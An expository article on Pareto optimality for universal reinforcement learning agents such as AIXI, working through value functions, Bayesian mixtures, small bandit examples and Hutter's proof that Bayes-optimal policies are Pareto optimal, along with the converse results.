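# Pareto optimality as a criterion for universal agents

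## Agents, environments and the value of a policy

A universal agent is an idealised decision-maker meant to do well in any environment that a computer could simulate. The standard example is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI needs more computation than any machine can supply, so theorists judge it by mathematical criteria instead of by running it. One such criterion is Pareto optimality, a notion from economics. An agent is Pareto optimal over a set of environments if no other agent does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. Hutter proved that AIXI meets this criterion.

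The criterion compares agents by how well they perform. The definition of performance comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies agents that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward.

### The cycle of action and percept

The agent and environment interact in discrete steps. At step t the agent outputs an action a_t, and the environment returns a percept e_t, consisting of an observation o_t and a numerical reward r_t. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot. Its actions are motor commands and network packets, its observations are camera and sensor data, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal.

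The history is the complete record so far, a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 and so on. Most of reinforcement learning assumes that the latest observation contains everything relevant to the future, so it uses less than the full history. A universal agent cannot assume this, because something it saw at the first step may matter at the millionth. Some of its mistakes may also be impossible to undo.

A policy π is a rule that takes any history h and gives a probability π(a | h) to each action a. A policy is deterministic if, for every history, it gives some action probability 1; otherwise it is stochastic. Since a policy covers every possible history, including those the agent will never reach, it fully specifies the agent's behaviour, and the literature uses "agent" and "policy" interchangeably. An environment ν takes a history and the newest action and gives a probability to each percept. Together, a policy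 and an environment determine the probability of every history, which is the product of the policy's probabilities for the actions and the environment's probabilities for the percepts.

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) depicts the agent and its environment as two Turing machines, the standard abstract model of a computer. Each machine reads the tape that the other writes and has a private work tape. This model assumes that the agent is outside its environment and affects it only through its actions. The assumption is accurate for a chess program, but Leike concedes that it is often false for a robot whose processor is part of the world it acts in. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) have since developed a version of the theory in which the agent models itself as part of its world. The classical results on Pareto optimality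 use the model that separates agent and environment.

### Value and discounting

An infinite sum of rewards may have no finite total. The usual remedy is to keep every reward between 0 and 1 and to give the reward at step t a weight γ_t ≥ 0, the discount, such that all the weights together have a finite sum. Write Γ_t = γ_t + γ_{t+1} + … for the weight that remains from step t onwards. The value of policy π in environment ν, after a history h that ends just before step t, is the expected discounted reward still to come, divided by this remainder:

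V_ν^π(h) = (1/Γ_t) · E[ γ_t r_t + γ_{t+1} r_{t+1} + … ]

Here E is the average over all the ways the history can continue when π acts in ν. Dividing by Γ_t keeps the value between 0 and 1 at every step. If Γ_t is 0, the value is 0 by convention. V_ν^π without a history is the value at the start, which is the value used to compare policies for Pareto optimality.

The discount determines how far ahead the agent looks. A finite lifetime of m steps corresponds to γ_t = 1/m up to step m and 0 afterwards. Geometric discounting, by far the most common choice, sets γ_t = γ^t for some constant γ below 1, so the agent looks equally far ahead at every age. With γ = 1/2, the next seven steps always contain more than 99 per cent of the remaining weight. Under power discounting, γ_t = t^(−β) with β above 1, the agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age. In every case the far future has little effect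 on value, because two policies that act alike for the first k steps differ in starting value by at most Γ_{k+1}/Γ_1 in any environment. With γ = 1/2 and k = 10, this bound is less than one part in a thousand.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe a "perilous" environment simple enough to work through by hand. Action 2 gives twice the reward of action 1, but each time the agent takes it, there is a 1/2 chance that the environment ends immediately and gives no further reward. Let the rewards be 1/2 and 1 (half of Wyeth and Hutter's, to stay within the range), and let γ_t = 2^(−t), so that Γ_1 = 1.

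The policy that always takes action 1 earns 1/2 at every step, and its value is 1/2 · (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 1/2. The policy that always takes action 2 collects its reward at step t only if the environment has survived t gambles, which has probability 2^(−t). The weight on that reward is also 2^(−t), so the policy's value is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3, which is lower than the value of always taking action 1.

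For a stochastic policy it is easier to go one step at a time, with an identity that holds for every policy and environment:

Γ_t · V_ν^π(h) = E[ γ_t r_t + Γ_{t+1} · V_ν^π(h a_t e_t) ]

One policy tosses a fair coin at every step to choose between the two actions. Half of the remaining weight always falls on the current step, and if the environment continues, the agent faces the same prospects as at the start, with value V. Action 1 is worth 1/4 now plus V/2 later. Action 2 is worth 1/4 now plus V/4 later, because the environment continues only half the time after it. Averaging the two gives V = 1/4 + 3V/8, so V = 2/5.

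### An unknown environment and a class of candidates

If the agent knows its environment, finding the best policy only requires calculation. A policy is optimal in ν if no policy has a higher value there after any history, and with finitely many actions and percepts such a policy always exists. Hutter calls the assumption of a completely known environment unrealistic and says it trivialises the problem. A robot, for example, has to learn what its world is like, and it loses reward while learning and may be destroyed.

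The true environment, which the literature calls μ, is unknown, but the theory assumes that it belongs to a known class M of candidates. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because if anything could follow any history, the agent could learn nothing from experience. The class may be infinite, but it must be countable (its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3, …), because the agent will need to give each candidate a positive weight, and uncountably many positive weights cannot have a finite sum.

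When there is more than one candidate environment, there may be no policy that is optimal in all of them. Suppose the perilous environment has a harmless twin, identical except that action 2 never ends anything. Always taking action 2 has value 1/3 in the perilous environment and 1 in the twin. Always taking action 1 has value 1/2 in both. The optimal policy for the perilous environment begins with action 1 and the optimal policy for the twin begins with action 2, so no policy is optimal in both. Leike states the general problem as maximising expected reward in whichever environment from M is the true one, and deliberately leaves open how to trade success in one environment against failure in another.

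### What "all computable environments" means

The assumption that μ lies in M is weak only if M is large. Leike argues that the class of all computable environments is large enough for practical purposes, since current physical theories are computable and nothing suggests that the universe is incomputable. The exact class that AIXI considers is the lower semicomputable chronological conditional semimeasures, which Leike and Hutter (2015) define in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*.

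A *semimeasure* is like a probability distribution, except that the probabilities of the possible next percepts need only add up to at most 1. In the perilous environment, for example, they add up to 1/2 after action 2. The missing probability can be read as the chance that the environment ends or that the agent dies, though Leike and Hutter regard semimeasures as mainly a technical trick and say that nothing depends on this reading. Semimeasures are needed because of computability. To build an agent on a class of environments, one must be able to list the class, which is done by listing programs. But Wyeth and Hutter explain that no algorithm can tell which programs define proper probabilities and which at some point stop producing predictions, so the list has to include both.

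*Conditional* means that the environment assigns probabilities only to percepts, given the actions. We write ν(e_1…e_t ‖ a_1…a_t) for the probability of these percepts if the agent takes these actions. Leike prefers "contextual" because this expression is not derived from a joint distribution over actions and percepts. *Chronological* means that percepts up to step t do not depend on actions after step t.

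*Lower semicomputable* means that some program, given any actions and percepts, prints a rising sequence of fractions that converges to the probability. The program doesn't have to give a bound on the remaining error. A computable function also has a program that prints a falling sequence converging to the same value, so one can calculate the probability to any accuracy. The class is therefore somewhat wider than the shorthand "all computable environments" suggests. In places Leike uses a narrower class, whose members are computable in the strict sense and do not leak. Both classes are countable, because each environment comes from a program and there are only countably many programs.

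### The mixture and its weights

An agent that does not know which candidate is true can average over all of them. Give each environment ν in M a weight w_ν > 0, with the weights adding up to at most 1. The mixture ξ is the weighted average:

ξ(e_1…e_t ‖ a_1…a_t) = Σ_ν w_ν · ν(e_1…e_t ‖ a_1…a_t)

The mixture behaves like an environment in its own right, and the value of a policy in it is the weighted average of the policy's values in the members: V_ξ^π = Σ_ν w_ν V_ν^π. Experience shifts the weights. After a history h, the weight of ν becomes

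w(ν | h) = w_ν · ν(e_1…e_t ‖ a_1…a_t) / ξ(e_1…e_t ‖ a_1…a_t)

which is Bayes' rule. Environments that gave the actual percepts a high probability gain weight, and those that gave them a low one lose it. The value of a policy in ξ after h is again a weighted average, now with these posterior weights.

In a mixture that gives the perilous environment and its harmless twin a weight of 1/2 each, always taking action 1 has value 1/2. Always taking action 2 has value (1/3 + 1)/2 = 2/3, the highest value any policy can achieve. A policy with the highest possible value in the mixture is Bayes-optimal, so here the Bayes-optimal policy gambles by taking action 2. If the environment survives one gamble, the posterior weight of the perilous environment drops from 1/2 to 1/3, and if it survives ten, the weight drops to 1/1025. For an agent that only ever takes action 1, both weights stay at 1/2, because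 the two environments respond to that action in the same way. If the true environment is the perilous one, the Bayes-optimal policy earns only 1/3, while always taking action 1 would earn 1/2.

Equal weights are natural for two candidate environments but impossible for infinitely many. AIXI gives more weight to simpler environments, and it measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity. Given a universal Turing machine U, which can run every program, the Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x and halt. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short program prints it, but the results of a million coin tosses usually need a program about as long as the results themselves. The complexity K(ν) of an environment ν is the complexity of its number in the list of all environments in the class.

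AIXI's weights are w_ν = 2^(−K(ν)). An environment whose shortest description is 20 bits long has a weight of about one in a million, and each further bit halves the weight. If no program on U is the beginning of another, the weights add up to at most 1 by Kraft's inequality. No program computes K, but a program can approximate it from above by finding ever shorter programs, and so approximate the weights from below. The mixture ξ of all the environments in the class is therefore lower semicomputable too, and so is itself a member of the class.

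These definitions all depend on the universal machine U. If a translator from one universal machine to another is c bits long, switching machines changes K by at most about c and each weight by a factor of at most about 2^c. The choice of machine turned out to matter a good deal for an agent that acts on its predictions, although in 2003 Hutter described AIXI's dependence on it as slight.

### AIXI

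AIXI is the policy that is optimal for ξ when the class contains all computable environments and the weights are 2^(−K(ν)). At each step it considers every action, every percept that might follow and its probability under ξ, the best reply to each percept, and so on to the horizon. It then takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward. When two actions tie, both are optimal, so strictly there are several AIXIs even for a fixed machine. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) uses the name more broadly, for the optimal policy for a mixture over any countable class, while Leike reserves it for the computable environments with weights proportional to 2^(−K(ν)).

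AIXI is a mathematical ideal, not a program. Hutter called it "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a computation could approach its choices without ever being certain of them. But Leike proved that no computation converges to AIXI's exact behaviour even in the limit, although for any chosen margin, some computation converges to a policy whose value is within that margin of AIXI's. AIXI assumes a computable world but is not computable itself, so its own environments cannot contain it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) places universal AI at the theoretical endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence. Leike advises treating AIXI as a description of what a very capable learning agent would be like with the engineering left out, not as a prescription for building one.

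## Stating the criterion and testing a policy for dominance

Hutter proved that a universal predictor incurs little more loss than a predictor that knows the true environment. No such theorem holds for agents whose actions change what happens, so he used weaker criteria for them, including Pareto optimality.

### The guarantee for predictors

A predictor sees a sequence of symbols one at a time. Before each symbol it makes a choice, and it then incurs a loss between 0 and 1 that depends on the choice and the symbol. Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* (2003), gives the example of choosing between an umbrella and sunglasses, a choice that has no effect on the weather. The umbrella has a loss of 0.1 in sunshine and 0.3 in rain, while the sunglasses have a loss of 0 in sunshine and 1 in rain. The umbrella therefore has the lower expected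 loss whenever the chance of rain is above 1/8.

If the true distribution μ is known, the best predictor makes the choice with the lowest expected loss under μ. The universal predictor does the same with the mixture ξ, using the weights 2^(−K(ν)). Let L_μ and L_ξ be the total expected losses of these two predictors over the first n symbols. The universal predictor's extra loss then satisfies

L_ξ − L_μ ≤ 2C + 2√(L_μ · C), where C = K(μ) · ln 2

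For a distribution with a complexity of 20 bits, C is about 13.9. If the informed predictor loses nothing, the universal one loses at most 28, however long the sequence. If the informed predictor loses 1,000, the universal one loses at most 263 more. If the informed predictor loses a million, the extra loss is at most about 7,500, less than one per cent of the informed predictor's loss.

The bound comes from the weight of μ in the mixture. Since ξ includes μ with weight w_μ, it gives every sequence at least w_μ times the probability that μ gives it. This limits the total expected discrepancy between the two sets of predictions, measured by relative entropy, to ln(1/w_μ), which equals C for these weights. Write d for the discrepancy at one step, and l_ξ and l_μ for the two expected losses at that step. Hutter, in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, shows that

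l_ξ ≤ (1 + A) · l_μ + (2 + 1/A) · d

for every A > 0. Adding this up over all the steps and setting A = √(C/L_μ) gives the bound.

Some extra loss is unavoidable. Given 2^n binary sequences, one for each possible string of n opening bits, any deterministic predictor gets all of the first n bits wrong on one of them. Hutter also constructs random sequences for which the extra errors of any deterministic predictor come within a factor of two of a slightly sharper form of the bound. He concludes that, computation aside, sequence prediction has a universal solution.

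### Why agents have no such guarantee

The proof assumes that the choices do not influence the environment. Hutter gives two examples of what goes wrong without this assumption. The first, HeavenHell, has two actions and two environments. The agent's first action leads either to reward 1 forever or to reward 0 forever, and the environments differ only in which action leads to which reward. A policy that knows the environment earns a total reward of m in m steps. Without this knowledge, a deterministic policy earns 0 in one of the two environments, and a policy that tosses a coin for the first action earns m/2 on average in both. In each case the shortfall grows in proportion to m, although both environments are very simple.

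The second example, OnlyOne, contains no traps. One of N actions always gives reward 1 and the others always give 0. A deterministic policy can only try the actions one after another, so in some environment it is wrong N − 1 times. Hutter chooses the environments so that N is roughly 2^K(μ). For a complexity of 20 bits, that means around a million errors, whereas a predictor on a deterministic sequence would make at most 28. The agent makes more errors because it learns from a wrong action only that this action is wrong, while a predictor sees the outcome whatever it predicts. For example, someone who carries an umbrella still sees the weather and can work out how well sunglasses would have done.

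A useful bound on an agent's shortfall therefore cannot depend only on the complexity of the environment. Hutter admitted that it was hard even to specify what to expect of a universally optimal agent, adding that "we cannot have a proof if we don't know what to prove".

### From predictors to agents

Hutter showed that the universal predictor is Pareto optimal, which means that no other predictor has an equal or smaller loss under every distribution in the class and a smaller loss under at least one. Statisticians use a closely related criterion, calling an estimator admissible if no other estimator does at least as well for every parameter value and better for at least one.

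The result for predictors dates from a 2002 technical report. In the same year, Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* applied the criterion to agents. Hutter starts from the fact that a policy designed for the true environment μ generally beats the Bayes-optimal policy in μ. This is only a weak objection to the Bayes-optimal policy, because the specialised policy probably does worse in other environments and the agent does not know μ. The objection would be serious if one policy did at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, because an agent could then switch to it without losing expected reward in any environment.

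For this reason Hutter regards Pareto optimality as "a necessary condition for an agent aiming to be optimal". He repeats the remark in his overview of AIXI, written in 2003 and posted online in 2007. A necessary condition can rule a policy out, but meeting it does little to show that the policy is good. Hutter also points out that a large gain in many environments may be worth a small loss in a few. The criterion does not account for such trade-offs, since a single loss, however small, prevents dominance.

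### The definition

A policy π′ *dominates* a policy π over a class M if

V_ν^π′ ≥ V_ν^π for every environment ν in M, and

V_ρ^π′ > V_ρ^π for at least one environment ρ in M.

A policy is *Pareto optimal* in M if no policy dominates it.

A policy fails the criterion if even one other policy dominates it, so showing that it passes requires ruling out every other policy. Often neither of two policies dominates the other, either because they have the same value in every environment or because each is better in some environment. For example, always taking action 1 is better in the perilous environment, while always taking action 2 is better in its harmless twin.

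The literature also says that a mixture "dominates" its members, meaning that it gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that each member gives it. The loss bound above uses this property, which is unrelated to comparing policies.

### An example with two arms

Suppose an agent pulls one of two arms at each of two steps. Each arm always gives a reward of 0 or always gives a reward of 1, so there are four possible environments. The pair (0,1) denotes the environment in which arm 1 gives 0 and arm 2 gives 1, and likewise for the others. The value of a policy is its average reward over the two steps.

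A policy that starts with arm 1 but switches to arm 2 if it receives a 0 dominates "always arm 1". In the environments (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), "always arm 1" scores 0, 0, 1 and 1, while the switching policy scores 0, 0.5, 1 and 1. The two behave differently only after arm 1 has given a 0. In this class, an arm that gives 0 once will always give 0, so switching never lowers the score and sometimes raises it.

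A deterministic policy has three decisions to make: which arm to pull first, what to do after a 0, and what to do after a 1. This gives eight policies:

| Policy | (0,0) | (0,1) | (1,0) | (1,1) | Policies that dominate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always arm 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Arm 1, switch after a 0 |
| Arm 1, switch after a 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | None |
| Arm 1, switch after a 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Always arm 1; both that switch after a 0; both that switch whatever happens |
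| Arm 1, then arm 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Both that switch after a 0 |
| Always arm 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Arm 2, switch after a 0 |
| Arm 2, switch after a 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | None |
| Arm 2, switch after a 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | Always arm 2; both that switch after a 0; both that switch whatever happens |
| Arm 2, then arm 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Both that switch after a 0 |

Only the two policies that switch after a 0 and stay after a 1 are Pareto optimal. They are the only ones that make sensible use of what they observe, so in this example the criterion selects the policies that learn. It does not determine which arm to try first, because starting with arm 1 is better in (1,0), starting with arm 2 is better in (0,1), and the definition gives neither environment more weight.

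Doing well in most environments is not enough either. "Always arm 1" earns as much as any policy could in three of the four environments, but it still fails because of the fourth.

Allowing stochastic policies does not change which policies in the table are Pareto optimal. The six that fail are still dominated by the same policies as before. To dominate either of the two that pass, a rival would have to score higher in one of the two middle columns, because every policy scores 0 in (0,0) and 1 in (1,1). The scores in the middle columns add up to at most 1.5 for every deterministic policy in the table, and therefore for any random mixture of them. Both Pareto optimal policies already reach 1.5, so a rival that scores higher in one middle column must score lower in the other. The general proof for Bayesian agents uses the same kind of sum, with weights on the environments.

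### What has to be fixed beforehand

Whether a policy is Pareto optimal can depend on the class of environments, the set of rival policies, the value function and the point at which one compares values. Calling a policy Pareto optimal therefore means little unless all four are specified.

Whether a policy is Pareto optimal depends on the class of environments. If the class contains only (0,0) and (1,1), all eight policies score (0, 1) and all are Pareto optimal. If (0,1) is added, another policy dominates "always arm 1". Adding environments can also make a dominated policy Pareto optimal, because a rival then has to match it in more environments. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal once the class contains all computable environments. Hutter had noted earlier that every algorithm for search and optimisation is Pareto optimal in the setting of the "no free lunch" theorems,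 where all algorithms do equally well on a uniform average over problems.

A policy is more likely to be Pareto optimal when it is compared with fewer rivals. Suppose an agent acts once, in one of two environments. Arm 1 gives a reward of 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, arm 2 does the reverse, and arm 3 gives 0.4 in both. Among deterministic policies, all three choices are Pareto optimal. But a fair coin toss between arms 1 and 2 has an expected reward of 0.5 in both environments, so it dominates arm 3. Hutter used deterministic policies for total reward and stochastic ones for discounted reward, and described the split as arbitrary. He had reason to think it harmless for his purposes, because some deterministic policy always achieves the highest value in a given environment. But the choice can change whether other policies are Pareto optimal, as it does for arm 3.

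The discount in the value function can by itself determine whether Pareto optimality excludes any policy. In the two-arm example, if only the first reward counts, every policy that starts with arm 1 scores (0, 0, 1, 1) and every policy that starts with arm 2 scores (0, 1, 0, 1), so all eight are Pareto optimal. If only the second reward counts, the two policies that switch arms only after a 0 both score (0, 1, 1, 1) and dominate the other six.

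Whether a predictor is Pareto optimal also depends on how its performance is measured. Hutter proved that the mixture ξ is Pareto optimal when error is the squared difference between its probabilities and the true ones, but found counterexamples for the absolute difference. He did not think this mattered much for decisions, since ξ is Pareto optimal for every loss function that, as in the umbrella example, assigns a loss to each combination of action and outcome.

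The definition above compares policies by their values at the start, as do Leike and Hutter, who take it from Hutter's 2005 book. A policy's starting value depends only on the histories it can produce. If we also distinguish policies by what they would do after other histories, such as what "always arm 1" would do after pulling arm 2, the example has 32 deterministic policies, four for each row of the table. Eight of them pass the test on starting values, including some that would choose a bad action after a history they never reach.

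A stricter test compares values again after every history, over only the environments that could have produced it. If arm 2 gives reward 0 on the first pull, only (0,0) and (1,0) remain. Pulling arm 1 next is worth 0 in the first and 1 in the second, while pulling arm 2 again is worth 0 in both, so a policy that would pull arm 2 again fails. The same reasoning determines the response to each of the other three one-step histories, so only two of the 32 policies pass, one for each opening arm. For discounted reward, Hutter proved the stricter version of his theorem, that the Bayes-optimal policy is Pareto optimal after every history.

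Checking a table by hand soon becomes impossible. With the same two arms and rewards of 0 or 1, five steps already allow 2^31 (more than two billion) deterministic ways of responding to the rewards. Ten steps allow 2^1023, which has 308 digits. AIXI's class also has infinitely many environments, so a proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal has to rule out all rival policies at once.

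## Proving that a Bayesian agent is Pareto optimal

Hutter's proof compares policies by their values in the mixture ξ, rather than in each environment separately. A policy that dominated the Bayes-optimal policy would have a higher value in ξ, which is impossible because the Bayes-optimal policy has the highest value there. Statisticians use the same idea. According to *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser, 2021), the main way to prove a procedure admissible is to show that it does best on average for suitable weights.

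### The proof

Let π* be a Bayes-optimal policy for a class M with positive weights w_ν, and suppose that some policy π′ dominates it. Then, as Hutter argues,

V_ξ^π′ = Σ_ν w_ν V_ν^π′ > Σ_ν w_ν V_ν^π* = V_ξ^π* ≥ V_ξ^π′

The line begins and ends with the same number, and the strict inequality would make that number greater than itself. This is impossible, so no policy dominates π*.

The two equalities hold because value is linear in the environment, so a policy's value in ξ is the weighted average of its values in the member environments. Value is an expectation, which multiplies rewards by probabilities and adds up the results, so averaging the probabilities also averages the values. The step would fail for a measure such as the median reward, which is not an expectation.

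The strict inequality follows from the assumption that π′ dominates π*. No term in the left-hand sum is smaller than its counterpart on the right, and π′ has a higher value than π* in at least one environment ρ. Since w_ρ is positive, the left-hand sum is larger by at least w_ρ · (V_ρ^π′ − V_ρ^π*). Both sums also have to be finite, because raising one term may not change a total that is infinite. They are finite because values are at most 1 and the weights add up to at most 1.

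The final inequality holds because π* has the highest value in ξ. A policy whose value in ξ is lower by ε may not be Pareto optimal, but the same calculation shows that any policy dominating it can gain at most ε/w_ρ over it in environment ρ. For example, if ρ has a weight of one in a million and ε is one in a billion, the gain is at most a thousandth.

In the two-arm example, suppose each of the four environments has weight 1/4. The two learning policies, which switch after a 0 and stay after a 1, then have a mixture value of 0.625, while the other six policies have at most 0.5. This is enough to show that both learning policies are Pareto optimal. Dominance doesn't determine which arm to try first, but the weights can. If (1,0) has more weight than (0,1), only the learning policy that starts with arm 1 is Bayes-optimal, and if (0,1) has more, only the one that starts with arm 2 is.

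### Why the weights must be positive

If all the weight is on (1,1), where both arms always give a reward of 1, every policy scores 1, so all eight are Bayes-optimal. This includes "always arm 1", even though the policy that starts with arm 1 and switches after a 0 dominates it. The proof fails at the strict inequality, because an improvement in an environment with zero weight adds nothing to the sum.

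If only one policy has the highest mixture value, it is Pareto optimal even when some environments have zero weight, as Duanmu and colleagues point out. Any policy that dominated it would have a mixture value at least as high, and no other policy does. For example, give (1,0) a weight of 2/3, (0,1) a weight of 1/3 and the other two environments zero. The policy that starts with arm 1 and switches after a 0 has a mixture value of 5/6, while every other policy in the table has at most 2/3. The switching policy is therefore Pareto optimal over all four environments.

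The result can fail when some weights are zero and the best policy is not unique. *On Experiments* (Van Rooyen, 2025) states that a decision rule is admissible if and only if it is Bayes-optimal for some prior, and does not require the prior to be positive. "Always arm 1" is a counterexample to the "if" direction because it is Bayes-optimal when all the weight is on (1,1) but is not admissible.

The proof requires comparing policies over the same class of environments that the mixture covers. Suppose all four environments have positive weight and (1,0) has more than (0,1), so the Bayes-optimal policy starts with arm 1. Over the smaller class of (0,1) and (1,1), this policy scores 0.5 and 1, while the learning policy that starts with arm 2 scores 1 in both and therefore dominates it. Similarly, a proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal over all computable environments does not show that it is Pareto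 optimal over a narrower class, such as board games.

The proof needs a further assumption if the class contains uncountably many environments. An integral then replaces the sum, and an improvement in a single environment adds nothing to an integral. But if values vary continuously across environments, an improvement in one environment extends to its neighbours, which together have positive weight. Hutter writes that under mild conditions most of his results remain valid in some form for such classes.

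### Any class, any positive weights

The proof assumes nothing else about the environments, which may depend on the whole history, change over time or contain traps. Hutter stresses that the theorem holds "with no conditions at all imposed on" the class. By contrast, his theorem about long-run performance in the same paper applies only to classes in which some policy eventually does well in every environment.

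The theorem can be this general because it guarantees so little. Suppose the two environments in HeavenHell, where the first action determines all later rewards, have weights of 0.51 and 0.49. The Bayes-optimal policy takes the action that is rewarded in the more likely environment, so it gets 1 there and 0 in the other environment, where it could have gotten 1. It is still Pareto optimal, because any policy that does better in the second environment does worse in the first.

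The proof also doesn't require the weights to be reasonable. A false environment may have a weight of 0.999999, as long as all the others have some weight too. The proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal therefore doesn't depend on its preference for simple environments, and the theorem can't justify choosing one set of weights, or one universal machine, over another. The weights do matter in a stronger, "balanced" version that Hutter derived from the same sum.

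### After every history

The proof above concerns values at the start. For discounted reward, Hutter shows that the same proof works after any history h. The posterior weights w(ν | h) replace the original weights, the values after h replace the starting values, and π* is a policy that is optimal in ξ after every history.

However, an environment that gives the actual percepts probability 0 has a posterior weight of 0. Hutter states the theorem for all environments in the class, but the strict inequality follows only for those with positive posterior weight.

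A class containing only (0,0) and (1,0) shows the difference. The Bayes-optimal policy pulls arm 1 first. If the reward is 0, only (0,0) remains, and either arm is an optimal second pull because both give 0. In (1,0), the second pull would give 1 from arm 1 and 0 from arm 2. If the comparison still included (1,0), a policy that stayed with arm 1 would dominate one that switched, although both are Bayes-optimal.

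Leaving out environments that give the observed percepts probability 0 does the agent no harm, because the true environment produced those percepts and so cannot be one of them. Environments that are merely unlikely are still included. For example, after an agent has survived ten gambles, the perilous environment has little weight left, but a policy that dominated the Bayes-optimal one would still have to do at least as well there.

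If ξ gives a history probability 0, the posterior weights are undefined and the theorem does not apply. This cannot happen with AIXI, because its class includes an environment with completely random percepts, which gives every sequence of percepts a positive probability.

### From Pareto optimality back to weights

Hutter's theorem shows that every policy that is Bayes-optimal for positive weights is Pareto optimal. The converse would be that every Pareto optimal policy is Bayes-optimal for some positive weights. Abraham Wald, who introduced statistical decision theory, proved results of this kind, known as complete class theorems. A class of procedures is complete if every procedure outside it is dominated by one inside it.

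Consider three deterministic policies in two environments. Policy A has values (0.9, 0.2), policy B has (0.2, 0.8) and policy C has (0.5, 0.4). None dominates another, so C is Pareto optimal among these three, but it is not Bayes-optimal for any weights. If the first environment has weight w and the second 1 − w, C has a higher mixture value than A only when w < 1/3, and a higher value than B only when w > 4/7.

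The converse therefore fails for deterministic policies, but it holds if the agent can randomise. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin once, at the start, to choose between A and B, and then follows the chosen policy throughout. This has values (0.55, 0.5), which beat C in both environments, so C is no longer Pareto optimal. The Pareto optimal policies are now A, B and every random choice between them. A is Bayes-optimal when w is at least 6/13, and B when w is at most 6/13. At 6/13, A, B and every random choice between them tie, with a mixture value of about 0.52.

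Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021), in *Aggregation of Pareto Optimal Models*, explain the general proof geometrically. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its values in the different environments. Random choices between two policies fill the line segment between their points, so the achievable points form a convex set, one that contains the segment between any two of its points. For any Pareto optimal policy, the region where every coordinate is at least as high as that policy's is also convex, and it shares only one point with the achievable set. A line can separate two convex sets that touch in this way, or a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent if there are more than two environments.

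The weights are the line's coefficients, scaled to sum to 1. In the example, the line through A and B is 6x + 7y = 6.8, and dividing its coefficients by 13 gives weights of 6/13 and 7/13. No achievable point lies above the line, so no policy has a higher weighted sum than A or B. The coefficients cannot be negative, because some points with higher values in every environment would then lie on the same side of the line as the achievable points.

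This argument allows some of the weights to be zero. Suppose the achievable points fill a quarter circle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The point (1, 0) is Pareto optimal, because no other point has as high a first coordinate. But it has the highest weighted sum only if the second environment has zero weight, because with any positive weight on that environment, a point slightly further along the arc has a higher sum.

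Curved boundaries like this one require infinitely many policies. Duanmu and colleagues cite a classical theorem that applies when the class is finite and every policy is a random choice among finitely many policies. Under these conditions, every admissible policy is Bayes-optimal for some weights that are all positive. An agent with a finite lifetime and finitely many actions and percepts has only finitely many deterministic policies. For such an agent and a finite class, the Pareto optimal policies are therefore exactly those that are Bayes-optimal for some positive weights. Choosing a Pareto optimal policy then amounts to choosing weights, as van Rooyen observes, but Pareto optimality does not determine which weights to choose.

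For infinite classes, Wald's theorems need strong assumptions of compactness and continuity, and without them some admissible procedures are not Bayes-optimal for any ordinary prior. Duanmu and colleagues therefore allow infinitesimal weights, which are positive but smaller than every ordinary positive number. They prove that, in any decision problem that allows randomisation, a procedure is admissible if and only if it is Bayes-optimal for some prior whose weights are all positive, though possibly infinitesimal.

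### Why the converse fails for AIXI's class

With an infinite lifetime and ordinary positive weights, the converse fails for the class of all computable environments. The policy that always takes action 1 is a counterexample. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal over this class, so this one is too. But it is computable, and *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that no computable policy is optimal for the mixture AIXI uses.

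The proof constructs an environment in which the given policy does badly. For the policy that always takes action 1, let μ be the environment that gives reward 0 as long as the agent takes action 1, and reward 1 forever once it takes any other action. A simple program computes μ, so μ belongs to the class and has positive weight w_μ.

The policy receives only zeros in μ. As a run of zeros gets longer, its probability under ξ never rises, but it also never drops below w_μ, because μ alone contributes that much. This probability therefore converges to a positive limit, so after a long enough run, the probability under ξ that the zeros will continue forever is close to 1. The value in ξ of continuing to take action 1 approaches 0.

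The posterior weight of μ stays at or above w_μ, since μ assigns probability 1 to every zero observed. Taking action 2 leads to reward 1 forever in μ, so its value in ξ is at least w_μ. Eventually the value of continuing with action 1 falls below w_μ, and from then on switching to action 2 is better. The policy never switches, so it is not Bayes-optimal.

The same construction works for any deterministic computable policy π. The environment gives reward 0 while the agent acts as π would, and reward 1 forever after the agent first acts differently. The policy must be computable because the environment's program has to calculate what π would do. AIXI is therefore not computable. If it were, the class would contain such an environment for AIXI, and AIXI would not be optimal for its own mixture.

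The converse requires only one set of positive weights that makes the policy Bayes-optimal, so an argument that refutes it has to work for every set of positive weights. Leike and Hutter state their theorem for the weights that come from any universal machine. The argument uses only the fact that w_μ is positive, so it also covers all other positive weights.

Leike and Hutter define policies as deterministic, but the result extends to stochastic ones. A stochastic policy that is optimal after every history gives positive probability only to optimal actions. If it were computable, a program could calculate its probabilities until it found an action whose probability was definitely above 0, and then take that action. This program would be a deterministic, computable, optimal policy, which the theorem excludes.

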